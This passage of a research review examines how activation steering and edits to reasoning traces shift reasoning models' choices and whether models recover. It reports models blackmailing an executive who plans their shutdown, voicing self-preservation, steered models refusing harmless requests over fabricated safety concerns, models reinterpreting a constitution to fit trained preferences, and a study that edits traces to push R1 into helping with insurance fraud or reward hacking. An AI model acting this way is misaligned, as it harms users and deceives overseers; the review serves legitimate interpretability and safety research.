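| Question with a checkable answer | −3 | −1 | +2 | −2 | back to the unsteered choice |
| Weak preference, no outside standard | 0 | −1 | +2 | +1 | further toward the steered choice |
| Strong preference, no outside standard | 0 | −4 | +2 | −2 | back to the unsteered choice |

So if the argument is right, strong preferences can recover after steering without outside help, while weak ones drift further the longer the model thinks. A written rule or a record of earlier reasons should make recovery more common. Rationalisations should also need fewer false premises, because a reason like "the gamble pays more on average" may be true.

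No experiment has tested these predictions by steering a reasoning model, but several others bear on them. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) put misleading hints, such as a claim that an expert favours answer A, in the prompts of three models, including the reasoning model Qwen3-8B. Across the models, they kept their original answers most often on algebra problems and switched to the hinted answer considerably more often on commonsense questions. This fits the argument, since algebra offers a firmer standard. However, commonsense questions have right answers too, and a hint gives the model a stated reason to weigh, which a vector does not.

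Cox and colleagues found evidence to the contrary. They replaced a model's reasoning with a slightly altered version that implied the opposite answer. On average across the five chat models, this changed 68% of answers about anachronisms but only 18% of judgements about social acceptability. The social judgements changed least even though they have the looser standard. The models may have strongly favoured one answer to such simple questions as whether "keeping things clean" is appropriate, in which case the strong preference in the table would explain the result.

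### Written reasons as a standard

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether models notice a false report of their own choice. Fifteen models chose which of two AI responses was better and gave reasons. Wu then calmly told them that they had chosen the other response and asked them to elaborate. Nine models accepted the false report in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six accepted it in 4% to 33%.

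DeepSeek-R1 accepted 1.5% of false reports when its written reasons were still in the conversation, but 51.7% when it had given only a bare label such as "A", even though its earlier choice was visible in both cases. Without written reasons, acceptance also rose significantly in three other models and fell in one, while six models still caught nearly every false report.

When a model accepts the false report, it may rationalise a preference it never had. DeepSeek-V3 rejected one response as "unhelpful and repetitive", but when Wu told it that it had preferred that response, it praised the same text as focused, clear and relevant. People do this too. In a companion study, 50 participants noticed only 9% of 200 such swaps.

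The models also accepted false reports more often when their original preference was weak, as the argument predicts. But Wu counted a preference as weak if it disagreed with the human annotators' choice, which is only a rough measure of strength. Written reasons didn't stop the models from giving in to open disagreement. When Wu correctly stated a model's choice but said the other response was much better, the median model gave in 91% of the time. These experiments changed what the model was told, not its activations, so they show only that written reasons can serve as a standard for some models.

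### A written rule is not always enough

A clear standard in the prompt can also fail. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) used reinforcement learning to train copies of Llama 3 8B Instruct to reason before answering and to prefer either risky options, safe options, immediate rewards or delayed rewards. The researchers then gave each copy a written "constitution" that asked for the opposite preference.

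As training went on, the models followed the constitution less and increasingly reinterpreted or played down its principles to justify their trained preference. This happened both in models trained to prefer risk and in models trained to prefer safety. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rated how motivated the reasoning was on a scale from 1 to 5. When one of the researchers rated 50 examples by hand, 46 of the scores were within one point of Gemini's.

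The main prompt asked the model what it thought the right answer was before it went through the constitution, which may have encouraged it to defend that view. A more direct prompt usually produced the same trend, but less smoothly. The researchers also changed the models by training, which may change how a model treats instructions in ways that a steering vector does not. Still, the result rules out the simplest form of the argument, that a model corrects itself whenever the prompt contains a standard. The model must also give that standard enough weight, and it didn't in the Baby Shark trace.

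### Reasons for a steered preference

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* provides the most direct evidence on steered preferences. Steering with its preference vector moved Gemma-3-27B's probability of choosing a task from about 1% to 99%. Gemma is not a reasoning model, but in a separate test the researchers steered its answers to open-ended requests, where it could give reasons. With negative steering, it refused harmless requests and cited "fabricated safety concerns". With strong positive steering, it turned down some work as beneath it.

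The stated reasons changed with the vector, as the argument implies. But the invented safety concerns count against the prediction that rationalised preferences need fewer false premises. A model may make up facts to support a preference even when it could just say it would rather not do the task. The closest parallel among reasoning models is the risk experiment by Tak and colleagues, where the effect of steering toward fear at least partly persisted through the reasoning.

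The argument also assumes that a steered model can no longer be guided by its original disposition. A further experiment on Gemma casts doubt on this, because 98% to 99% of the model's choices between tasks stayed the same after the researchers removed the preference direction from its activations. So its preferences must also depend on other directions, which the vector may leave mostly intact. A reasoning model might be able to draw on these when it reconsiders, but nobody appears to have tested this.

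## Does steering the reasoning last better than steering only the answer?

In the closest published comparison, steering only the reasoning trace shifted a model's choices about as much as steering both the trace and the final answer. So steering the trace can affect an answer that the model writes without steering. But nobody appears to have compared this with steering only the answer in a test of preferences, so we don't know which lasts better.

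### Four conditions

A full comparison needs four conditions, because a researcher can steer the trace or leave it alone, and can do the same with the answer. Suppose a model chooses a gamble in the following shares of cases (all numbers are invented):

| | Answer unsteered | Answer steered |
|---|---|---|
| Trace unsteered | 10% | 30% |
| Trace steered | 45% | 80% |

Three quantities follow from the table:

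- effect carried by the trace = 45 − 10 = 35 points
- direct effect on the answer = 30 − 10 = 20 points
- interaction = 80 − 45 − 30 + 10 = 15 points

Together they make up the 70-point rise from 10% to 80%. The interaction is the part that appears only when both are steered. Its formula comes from mediation analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how a cause acts through intermediate steps. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives the general version.

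The trace alone accounts for 35 points of the 70-point effect, or half. If we also credit the interaction to the trace, its share is 50 points, or 71%.

Much of this interaction also comes from measuring in percentage points. In log-odds, steering the trace adds 2.00 and steering the answer adds 1.35. Adding both to the baseline of −2.20 gives 1.15, which is a probability of 76%. So 11 of the 15 points would appear even if the two effects just added in log-odds, as Bigelow and colleagues found for steering and prompt evidence.

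The comparison also has to be fair to answer-only steering. A trace may have hundreds of tokens and an answer only one or two, so steering the trace applies the vector at far more positions. A model also computes each token from the activations at the position before it, so if the answer is a single letter and steering begins at that letter, the model has already chosen it. Checking whether the vector changes the model's predictions at all would catch this problem. Liu and Sreedhar's null result for steering the answer span is hard to interpret because their steering barely changed the predictions they checked.

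Even a fair version of this test would compare the size of the two effects, not how long they last. In the trace-only condition, the model answers after steering has stopped, but in the answer-only condition, it answers while the vector is still on. To compare how long the effects last, the researcher would have to ask for the choice again later, with the vector off in both conditions.

### Stored activations

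Switching off the steering vector at the end of the trace does not remove all of its influence. For every token it processes, a model stores two vectors per attention layer, called a key and a value, in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them. The key helps determine how much later tokens attend to that token, and the value is the information they receive from it. If the model was steered while it processed the trace, it uses the altered keys and values when it generates the answer. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) uses this effect deliberately, changing the cache once to steer the text that follows.

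Huang and Liu (*When Every Choice Is Correct*, 2026) showed that stored activations alone can change a choice. They asked Qwen3-4B to pick a whole number from 1 to 30. They changed one neuron's activation at the last position before the number, then removed the change before the model processed the first digit. The answer changed from 17 to 15. Both numbers start with 1, so the text was identical until the second digit. When they swapped the affected keys and values between the two runs, each run continued exactly as the other had.

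The choice was close before the change, with probabilities of about 60% for 17 and 40% for 15. Huang and Liu selected this prompt because it was the only one of 18 in which an intervention had changed the leading answer. On another prompt, where 17 was much further ahead, the stored activations had some influence, but the answer stayed at 17. Stored activations can change the answer when the choice is close, but the experiment doesn't show how often they do.

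Stored keys and values may matter more for general dispositions than for skills. Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, fine-tuned three models with up to 8 billion parameters on 12 tasks, then had the original models write answers while reading keys and values from the fine-tuned versions. Dispositions such as sycophancy transferred substantially, but skills such as extracting data into a fixed format mostly did not. For example, Qwen2.5-7B never gave misaligned answers before fine-tuning on bad medical advice and gave them 7.2% of the time afterward. The original model gave them 4.8% of the time when it read the fine-tuned model's keys and values throughout.

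The transfer result comes from fine-tuning, which may work differently from steering. Much of the transfer came from a few positions in the prompt, especially the last one. If the same is true of steering, the results would depend heavily on whether the researcher also steers the prompt, and part of the effect of many "reasoning" interventions could come from the last prompt token.

To isolate the effect of a trace's words, the researcher has to copy the text, discard the stored activations and have the unsteered model read the text from scratch before it answers. Suppose the invented model chooses the gamble 45% of the time when it keeps the stored activations, but 32% when it gets only the text. The words then account for 22 points of the trace's 35-point effect, and the stored activations add the other 13.

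The reverse test is to have the model read an unsteered trace with the vector on, then answer with it off. The words are the same as without steering, so any change in the answer must come from the stored activations. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) gives a reason to run this test, because it found that steering the activations of a single reasoning step, without changing its words, could make a model use or disregard the step, and that this could change the answer.

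*Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) tests whether the text of a reasoning trace can carry the influence of a misleading cue after the cue is removed from the prompt. The researchers cut each trace every four sentences, placed the text before each cut after the same question without the cue, and sampled 30 answers per cut. Any remaining shift toward the wrong answer had to come from the text. Comparing the cuts also shows where in the trace the influence builds up. The same procedure would work for a trace written under steering.

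### Fear, sadness and money

Tak and colleagues ran the closest comparison on preferences in the emotion experiments mentioned earlier. They made their vectors from texts labelled as emotional or neutral, scaled them to length one, and added them at two neighbouring layers. Most of the choice results come from Qwen3-4B with thinking on, steered at strengths between 20 and 40. They also tested Qwen3-8B, a reasoning version of Olmo 3 and two ordinary Llama 3.1 chat models. The models always chose the most probable next token, so none of the differences came from random sampling.

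In the risk task, the model chose between a sure sum of $10 to $100 and a gamble with a stated probability between 30% and 70%. The gamble's average payoff was 5% to 15% above or below the sure sum. As the strength of the fear vector rose, the utility exponent ρ fell from about 0.95 to about 0.8, which is enough to change some choices when the options are this close in value. For example, a model with a ρ of 0.95 would choose a 30% chance of $383, which pays $115 on average, over a sure $100, but a model with a ρ of 0.8 would take the $100.

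In the loss task, the model could accept or reject a bet with equal chances of winning one sum and losing another. Without steering, it accepted bets once the possible gain was about equal to the possible loss. As fear steering got stronger, the gain needed for it to accept rose to about $1.50 for each dollar of possible loss.

The ambiguity task offered a choice between a bet with a known 50% chance of winning and one with unknown odds. The unsteered model strongly preferred the known odds. Steering toward sadness weakened this preference, especially when the stakes were high. Researchers have found a similar effect of sadness in people.

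These changes in preferences are graded, but at high enough strengths the model became less responsive to the payoffs, so changes in its choices no longer reflected only a different attitude to risk. Emotion steering also made the models' choices slightly less consistent, for instance when the same options appeared in a different order.

### Steering only the thinking

In an appendix, Tak and colleagues repeated some of these tests on Qwen3-4B at a strength of 40, applying the vector only during the trace. They compared this with their usual method of steering every token the model wrote. The comparison covered risk choices, the utility exponent, the model's weighting of probabilities and its attitude to losses, but not ambiguity.

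The two methods produced broadly similar shifts, though some quantitative details differed. Limiting steering to the trace did not reliably weaken the effect, which suggests to Tak and colleagues that a substantial part of it passes through the trace.

That seems right, but they do not say whether the model kept its stored activations when it began the answer. Ordinary text generation would keep them, so the effect may have passed through those activations as well as the words. They also used only one strength, at the top of their range for this model, where both methods may have been near their maximum effect.

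The comparison has no answer-only condition either. It covers only the bottom row of the two-by-two table, and very different models could have the same bottom row. Here are two more invented examples:

| | Neither | Trace only | Answer only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 75% | 12% | 80% |
| Model B | 10% | 75% | 70% | 80% |

In both models, steering the trace alone does almost as much as steering everything. In model A, steering the answer alone does very little, so nearly all of the effect comes from the trace. In model B, steering either part alone produces most of the effect, and the interaction is 80 − 75 − 70 + 10 = −55 points. Tak and colleagues' results are compatible with either model.

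A model has often made its choice by the end of the trace and only has to repeat it, which might make Model A seem more plausible. But the answer sometimes departs from the trace. Tak and colleagues show an unsteered trace in which Qwen3-8B has to choose between $20 and $30. The model reasons that it can't receive money, concludes that it should respond "Indifferent", and then answers $30. If the answer can depart from the trace without steering, a vector applied only to the answer could plausibly change it too.

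Other results from the same experiments suggest that the reasoning trace matters. Steering toward anger tended to make models assign more blame and recommend harsher punishment in short legal cases when thinking was on. In some models, the effect weakened, disappeared or reversed when thinking was off. However, turning thinking off also removes most of the tokens that the vector can act on, as in the tool experiments.

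*Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) reports that steering changed refusal in a small R1 distill far less when the model kept its unsteered reasoning trace than when it rewrote the trace under steering. The paper also reports that about half of the effect remained when the rewritten trace was used without steering.

### Steering the prompt, the reply or part of the trace

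Most other steering experiments can't separate the effect of steering the trace from the effect of steering the answer, because the vector was applied during both. Cox and colleagues, for example, note that their steering also covered the answer tokens. A few studies steer only one part of the text, but none directly tests preferences in a steered reasoning trace.

In *TrustMI*, Lasnier, Froger and colleagues (2026) steered how much a model relies on claims it can't check, such as a user's statement that they are a qualified professional. They trained one set of vectors for the user's message and another for the model's reply, using pairs of replies that completed the same request but differed in whether they trusted the user. Another language model then judged whether steered or unsteered replies to new messages were more trusting. Both sets shifted trust by similar amounts in six models.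 The two sets pointed in quite different directions, so a vector that works in one part of the text may not be the best one for another. A fair comparison of steering the reasoning with steering the answer may therefore need separate vectors for each.

With thinking on, the effect on Qwen3.5-9B persisted through an unsteered reasoning trace. This is a harder test of persistence than switching the vector off just before the answer, because the model had a whole trace in which to reconsider. Berg and Kaiser similarly found that the effect of steering earlier turns carried over to a later choice, although their models had no reasoning trace before choosing.

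Within a trace, early steering may have a larger effect than late steering. *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026) divided the reasoning of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct into phases and steered it toward successful solutions. Steering one of the first two phases was often more effective than steering a later one, possibly because an early change can affect more of the remaining reasoning. Steering each phase with its own vector raised accuracy on school mathematics problems from 79.3% to 84.6%. But this is an ordinary chat model, and the steering moved it toward correct answers, so it introduced no error for later reasoning to correct.

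In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) used a full two-by-two design to study hints in prompts, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. They paired each version of a question, with or without the hint, with traces written with the hint and traces written without it. Even traces that never mentioned the hint carried part of its influence on the answer. A steering vector could work in the same way, by changing which considerations the model writes down without leaving an obvious sign of steering.

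Their design also avoids the problem with stored activations. When a trace written with the hint is paired with a question that lacks it, the model has to compute new activations for the trace. In a steering experiment the prompt stays the same, so researchers can easily continue from the old activations without noticing that steering has altered them.

Researchers can also estimate direct and indirect effects statistically, but the terms then mean something different. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) reports that strengthening a conversational feature improved accuracy both directly and through behaviours such as checking and backtracking. "Directly" here means only that the effect did not pass through the behaviours the researchers measured, so it could still have passed through other words in the trace.

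### Following its own words or recovering

The main argument that trace steering lasts is that the model treats its steered words as its own reasoning. Once the trace contains three reasons to gamble, the answer follows from those reasons whether or not the vector is still on. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) supports one step of this argument, finding that text inserted into a model's trace causally influences its output. By contrast, when only the answer is steered, the model has just written an unsteered case for the sure $500, and the vector has to overcome it within a few tokens.

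The opposing argument is that a longer trace gives the model more chances to recover. If the model had an independent 5% chance of returning to its unsteered choice each time it reconsidered, the steered choice would remain after five reconsiderations 77% of the time (0.95⁵), but after twenty only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). The 5% is invented, and the most important assumption, independence, may not hold. In the mathematics traces described earlier, models usually repeated the same answer, even after writing "wait". If steered preferences behave the same way, reconsiderations after the first few add little chance of recovery.

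Research on honesty gives the second argument some support. In *Think Before You Lie* (2026), models faced dilemmas in which they could be honest or deceptive. Reasoning tended to move their answers toward honesty, and deceptive answers were less stable than honest ones. A steered choice could be similarly unstable if the model is strongly disposed against it. However, the models often settled on an answer long before they stopped reasoning, and giving Gemini 3 Flash a larger reasoning budget made a negligible difference. So reasoning at all helped more than reasoning for longer. The researchers did not steer the models, and honesty may be a stronger disposition than a preference between two gambles.

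One of Tak and colleagues' traces shows a model repeatedly correcting itself under constant steering without recovering. They asked Qwen3-8B to choose between $105 tomorrow and $100 today, and steered it toward fear at a strength of 100, the top of their usual range for this model. It wrote "I'm shaking. Wait, no, that's not right" and turned back to the money. With the vector still on, it said several more times that it was panicking or shaking, corrected itself again, and lost track of the question. It finally chose the $100 today, whereas the unsteered model had answered "Indifferent".

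The trace-only condition is limited because steering stops when the reasoning stops, so the model never gets to reconsider without the vector. Switching the vector off partway through the trace and letting the model continue reasoning would test the recovery argument.

The formula from the previous section helps to show what such a test would measure. While steering is on, each reconsideration changes the log-odds by r (outside standard) + d (disposition) + s (steering). After it is switched off, s disappears, but the steered words are still there. If we write their effect as w, and count any leftover influence of the stored activations as k, the change becomes

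change = r + d + w + k

When there is no outside standard and k is zero, a disposition (d) of −1 and words (w) worth +0.5 make the model drift back toward the sure $500 by 0.5 per reconsideration, so a longer trace helps it recover. If the words are worth +1.5 instead, the model keeps moving toward the gamble by 0.5 per reconsideration even after steering stops, so a longer trace makes the steered choice more secure. These values are invented too, but they show that the two arguments disagree mainly about whether w outweighs d.

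The available evidence slightly favours the view that the written words make the effect of steering last. In McKenzie and colleagues' prefill test, unsteered Llama-3.3-70B seldom openly started again after off-topic text, even though such text is much easier to recognise as a mistake than an argument for a gamble. Steered trust also persisted through an unsteered trace, which suggests the same thing, though the stored activations of the steered text could be responsible in that case.

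Many chat formats for reasoning models drop the old trace when the user sends the next message, so the words of the trace can no longer influence the model unless the final answer repeated them. If the answer was only "the gamble", steering the trace and steering the answer leave the same text in the conversation. If the answer also gave reasons, those reasons stay in the conversation and might make the steered choice last longer. Written reasons had a similar effect in Wu's experiments, where they helped R1 reject false reports of its choice.

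## What happens when the words of the reasoning are edited instead of the activations?

When a question has a correct answer and researchers insert a mistake into a reasoning model's trace, the model usually still reaches that answer. Results are less consistent for choices with no correct answer. In one set of experiments, inserted sentences hardly changed the model's decision, but in another, a single thought inserted at the start of the trace changed most answers.

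Text edits are a useful comparison for activation steering because the intervention is visible and happens only once. If a researcher writes "the gamble looks better" into a trace, the model then continues without further interference. A steering vector usually keeps changing the activations while the model reconsiders. This may be why Llama-3.3-70B restarted more often without the vector than with it in the prefill test.

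*VERS* (2026) edited activations only once in each of 200 traces with correct answers. Researchers obtained a written description of the model's activations at a paragraph break and edited it to express doubt. They converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations and added the difference at that break. The next paragraph opened with doubt in 35.1% of continuations, compared with 8.8% without the edit. The test covered only that paragraph, so the final answers may not have changed.

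### The same sum edited in text and in activations

Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's CoT*, edited both the words and the activations at the same step of a trace. GPT-OSS 20B added three-digit numbers in a fixed format, such as "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546". They changed the second 511 to 611 and checked whether the next sum became 641 or stayed at 541. The model followed the edited number in only 21.1% of 256 additions.

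Kang, Musker and colleagues then left the text unchanged and swapped in activations from a run with the other number, one layer at a time. In the middle layers, the model mostly followed the change. In earlier and later layers, it mostly kept the original sum. They suggest that the early layers check the text for inconsistencies, and that an edit in the middle layers comes too late for this check.

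In a further test, the model followed the edited text 73.3% of the time when forced to use attention patterns from unedited runs, but 14.7% of the time when the patterns came from other edited runs. The model therefore seems to shift its attention away from a number that doesn't fit.

A steering vector added in the middle layers might escape such a check in the same way. But these researchers swapped activations between two sums rather than adding a steering vector, and Cox and colleagues had little success steering the same model's answers.

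The model also relied on agreement between parts of the trace. It followed a change to the first occurrence of 511 in 9.4% of cases and a change to the second in 21.1%, but it always followed when both changed. One inserted sentence may therefore fail because the rest of the trace contradicts it.

In a separate test, the model could write freely after an edit. In a sample of 60 continuations, it explicitly corrected the error in 73.3% and carried it through to a wrong answer in 3.3%. In the rest, it reached the right sum without first acknowledging the error, either by adding a step that cancelled it or by stating the correct total. Counting only explicit corrections would miss about a quarter of the continuations that reached the right answer.

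### Recovering from inserted mistakes

Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, studied nine reasoning models on mathematics, science and logic problems that all of them could solve. They cut each model's own trace at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length and made one of seven changes there:

- add a correct step written by another model;
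- paraphrase the whole trace so far;
- fill the last step with random characters;
- replace the last step with a Wikipedia paragraph;
- add a wrong step;
- insert an invented mathematical fact;
- replace the last step with the opening of reasoning on an unrelated topic.

The same model then continued the trace eight times and passed if at least five continuations reached the correct answer. Most models passed on nearly all problems regardless of how the trace was changed, though early changes did more harm and the smallest model recovered least. Two of the strongest models stayed above 99% even after five wrong steps with reasoning between them.

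About 15% of sentences in unedited traces expressed doubt. This share rose immediately after most edits and returned to normal within about five sentences. Even a correct step from another model could prompt "Wait, actually, that's correct", so in some cases the model may write "wait" because the writing is unfamiliar rather than because it has found an error.

Paraphrasing had the opposite effect and removed many expressions of doubt. The model continued in the more assertive style, and accuracy fell more consistently than after any other change. Von Recum and colleagues conclude that doubt helps models recover. They tested this directly by adding "Wait" after each change on the logic problems. This raised the pass rate by 20.5 percentage points when the change was unrelated reasoning near the start, but by less than one point when it was a wrong step, perhaps because the models already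 recovered from most wrong steps.

Recovery often made traces longer. The table shows the average change in length relative to the original trace, not counting the inserted text.

| Model | Wrong step | Unrelated reasoning | Wikipedia paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | +32% | +146% | +665% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | +20% | +32% | +57% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | +14% | +30% | +159% |
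| QwQ-32B | +16% | +35% | +167% |

However, length is an imperfect measure of recovery. Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus wrote about five times as much as before even when the inserted step was correct, so interrupting a trace may be enough to lengthen it for some models.

Longer distractions are harder to recover from. In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2026) interrupted each of 15 open models with the first fifth of its own reasoning about a different question. On mathematics questions that every model had solved in all eight attempts, the models recovered 74.9% of the time on average, compared with 59.1% on coding questions.

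Skill at mathematics did not predict recovery. AM-Thinking-32B had the highest average score on the mathematics benchmarks (82.6%) but recovered only 33.4% of the time. Qwen3-1.7B scored 59.9% and recovered 98.4% of the time. The four R1 distills ranged from 60.6% to 81.4%.

Interruptions at the very start reduced recovery the most. When Li and Goyal kept the first paragraph of the original trace, which usually restates the question, recovery rose above 83.5% for all but two models. Some failures may therefore have come from models losing track of the question rather than being persuaded by a bad argument.

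Several R1 distills appear in both studies, so the choice of models doesn't fully explain why recovery was less common here. A more likely reason is that von Recum and colleagues mostly changed a single step, while Li and Goyal inserted a long passage in the model's own style. A steered trace is more like the long passage.

Written errors also affect non-reasoning models. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) had 13 models, mostly general chat models, continue partial solutions to school mathematics problems. A wrong equation reduced the accuracy of small models by 50% to 60%, but larger models lost much less.

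### Training on flawed reasoning

Some training methods seem to improve recovery. Li and Goyal trained small models on traces from three teachers. Although every trace reached a correct answer, the students of AM-Thinking-32B recovered less often than the others. Reinforcement learning then removed this difference. This may be because it lets a model make mistakes and rewards it for recovering, whereas imitation shows it only successful traces. This matters for the R1 distills, which learned by imitation alone.

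Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B on solutions that began with one deliberate error, rewarding only a correct final answer. On 100 new problems with a flawed first step, the model solved 24%, compared with 19% for a model trained on the same problems without the errors. Both solved 41% of ordinary problems.

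The five-point gain could be due to chance, since each figure has a standard error of about four points. Amjith and colleagues adapted the method from RECAP, which Peng and colleagues had used to train models to recover from unsafe reasoning. Peng and colleagues report that RECAP made models less vulnerable to harmful prompts, which suggests that such training can also affect choices that can't be checked by calculation.

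### Sentences inserted into a blackmail decision

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, studied such a choice in four reasoning models, including R1. In the fictional scenario, the model is a company's email assistant and learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. It can accept the shutdown, argue against it, report him or blackmail him. Unlike a sum, this decision has no correct answer, though the models' training may still favour some options.

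The same prompt can lead to many different traces, so a single trace gives little evidence about what caused a decision. Macar and colleagues therefore cut traces at a chosen sentence and had the model write the rest 100 times. In an invented example, if 80 of 100 continuations end in blackmail when the model starts just before a sentence expressing doubt, and 60 do when it starts just after, the sentence has lowered the blackmail rate by 20 points.

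They used resampling to test whether an inserted sentence could deter the model from blackmail or, in a second scenario, from whistleblowing. The sentences expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns, considered consequences or alternatives, questioned the plan, or called for a pause. They came from four sources:

- the researchers, who wrote them by hand;
- other models' traces;
- the same model's traces from other contexts;
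- the model itself, which wrote many candidates at that exact point, from which the researchers kept those with the intended meaning.

Sentences of the last kind are called on-policy, because the model could plausibly have written them there. The others, called off-policy, had effects close to zero on the final decision. On-policy sentences had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail or whistleblowing. The pattern was similar at randomly chosen positions.

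The immediate effects differed less. In the blackmail scenario, 64.7% of handwritten sentences changed the direction of the reasoning within the next 128 characters, compared with 67.4% of on-policy ones. Models may therefore often have changed direction after a handwritten sentence and later returned to their original plan. A change of direction did not always lead away from blackmail. In one example, the sentence "But wait, is this really the right approach?" led the model from a technical plan to the idea of using the affair.

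Macar and colleagues suggest that off-policy sentences fail because they don't fit their surroundings, so the model ignores or corrects them. The sentences may also differ in quality. The off-policy "But I'm not sure" could appear anywhere, whereas the on-policy "However, that's speculative" responds to the specific plan just before it. Familiar wording is not always an advantage, though. On mathematics problems, the immediate effects were partly reversed, with 9.2% of handwritten sentences having no effect compared with 32.3% of on-policy ones.

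### How many times does an idea come back?

Deleting a sentence may not remove the idea, because the model can write it again later. Macar and colleagues measure this with a resilience score:

1. Cut the trace just before the sentence and have the model write the rest again.
2. Find the new sentence closest in meaning to the original, using the cosine similarity of their embeddings (vectors that represent meaning).
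3. If the similarity is above a threshold, the idea has returned. Add one to the score, cut the trace just before the new sentence, and repeat.
4. If it is below the threshold, stop.

Here is an invented example with a threshold of 0.6. The original sentence is "The sure $500 is safer."

| Resample | Closest new sentence | Similarity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "A guaranteed $500 avoids the risk." | 0.81 | 1 |
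| 2 | "I don't want to end up with nothing." | 0.68 | 2 |
| 3 | "The gamble pays $600 on average." | 0.35 | 2 (stop) |

The idea reappeared in the first two resamples but not in the third, so its resilience is 2. If the model wrote these sentences while researchers steered it toward the gamble, a high score would suggest that the model kept returning to the preference it has without steering.

In the blackmail traces, statements about self-preservation had the lowest resilience, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Removing the idea from the whole trace also had almost no effect on the outcome. Macar and colleagues measured the change by KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions:

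KL = Σ p × ln(p / q)

Here p is the probability of each outcome without the idea, and q is its probability with it. For self-preservation, the value was about 0.001 to 0.003. For comparison, a change from 50% to 53% when there are only two outcomes gives 0.0018. Sentences that set out a plan had larger effects. The models may therefore have written about survival without it driving the decision, although Macar and colleagues do not treat this as conclusive.

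### One inserted thought can be enough

Off-policy text can have a large effect in other settings. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* used 50 requests for lists with no single correct answer, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each list had an item that the models nearly always included, such as Einstein. The researchers began the trace with a thought about leaving this item out, and gave either an extreme reason (hatred of humans) or a plausible one (pseudoscientists have misused Einstein's name). The table shows how often the item still appeared.

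| Model | No inserted thought | Extreme reason | Plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% |

This experiment comes closest of the text experiments to testing preferences, and the models seldom returned to their usual answer. However, they may have followed the inserted thought as an instruction without changing their view of Einstein. The extreme reason worked about as well as the plausible one, or better, which suggests that the quality of the argument mattered little.

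When the researchers asked why the item was missing, the models rarely gave the extreme reason (from 1.0% of the time for Qwen3-8B to 17.9% for Qwen3-235B). They usually gave an unrelated explanation instead.

### Steering text at random points

A 2026 forum study compared three ways of editing a trace while the model was writing it:

- **Random insertion** added prepared steering text at random points, on average about once every tenth of the trace.
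- **Targeted substitution** waited for phrases such as "I should refuse" and replaced them with phrases such as "I will comply".
- **Resampling** also waited for certain phrases, but had the model rewrite the passage, up to ten times, until the phrase was gone.

The study tested five behaviours: complying with harmful requests, blackmail, complying when told that refusal would lead to retraining, recognising a test, and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). Most of these involve deciding how to behave rather than calculating a right answer. Random insertion generally worked best. Targeted substitution was competitive only on reward hacking, and resampling was ineffective on all five.

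Harmful requests were an exception at first because R1 refused them so quickly that there was little reasoning to edit. All three methods stayed near 0% until the researchers also added steering text to the prompt.

In one example, R1 was asked for advice on insurance fraud, and the researchers replaced its refusal with a promise to help. The model reconsidered and refused anyway, but it complied when they replaced the second refusal too. In other cases, which made up 17% of 30 failures with targeted substitution, the model complied in its reasoning but still refused in its final answer.

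### Why the two sets of results differ

Differences in method explain much of the apparent conflict between the forum study and *Thought Branches*, where handwritten text had little effect and resampling worked well.

"Resampling" means different things in the two studies. Macar and colleagues kept new sentences that expressed a chosen idea, such as doubt about blackmail. The forum study only rejected sentences that contained an unwanted phrase, so the model could express the same plan in other words. The resilience score measures this return of a rejected idea, so the fact that resampling failed in the forum study does not contradict *Thought Branches*.

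The inserted text also differed. Macar and colleagues mostly used general expressions of doubt or caution, which don't specify what the model should choose. The thought about Einstein and phrases such as "I will help with this request" state the desired decision outright.

The number of insertions probably matters too. Macar and colleagues tested sentences one at a time, while random insertion could repeat the message throughout the trace. In the addition experiment, GPT-OSS 20B usually rejected one changed number but always followed two that agreed. Repeated steering text might work for a similar reason, though neither study compared inserting a sentence once with inserting it several times.

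Repeated insertion is closer to activation steering, but a steering vector can also bias the reasoning without adding a sentence that stands out. Another experiment in *Thought Branches* better approximates this subtler bias. Macar and colleagues gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions that included a hint toward a wrong answer, and chose traces that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then moved the opening sentences of each trace to a prompt without the hint and let the model continue.

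The model gave the hinted answer more often as more of the trace was moved. The influence usually built up gradually, with no single sentence responsible, and the model did not immediately backtrack. It had also written "Wait" 30% less often when it saw the hint. These questions had right answers, so the model could in principle have checked its reasoning, but it still followed many small biases it had written itself.
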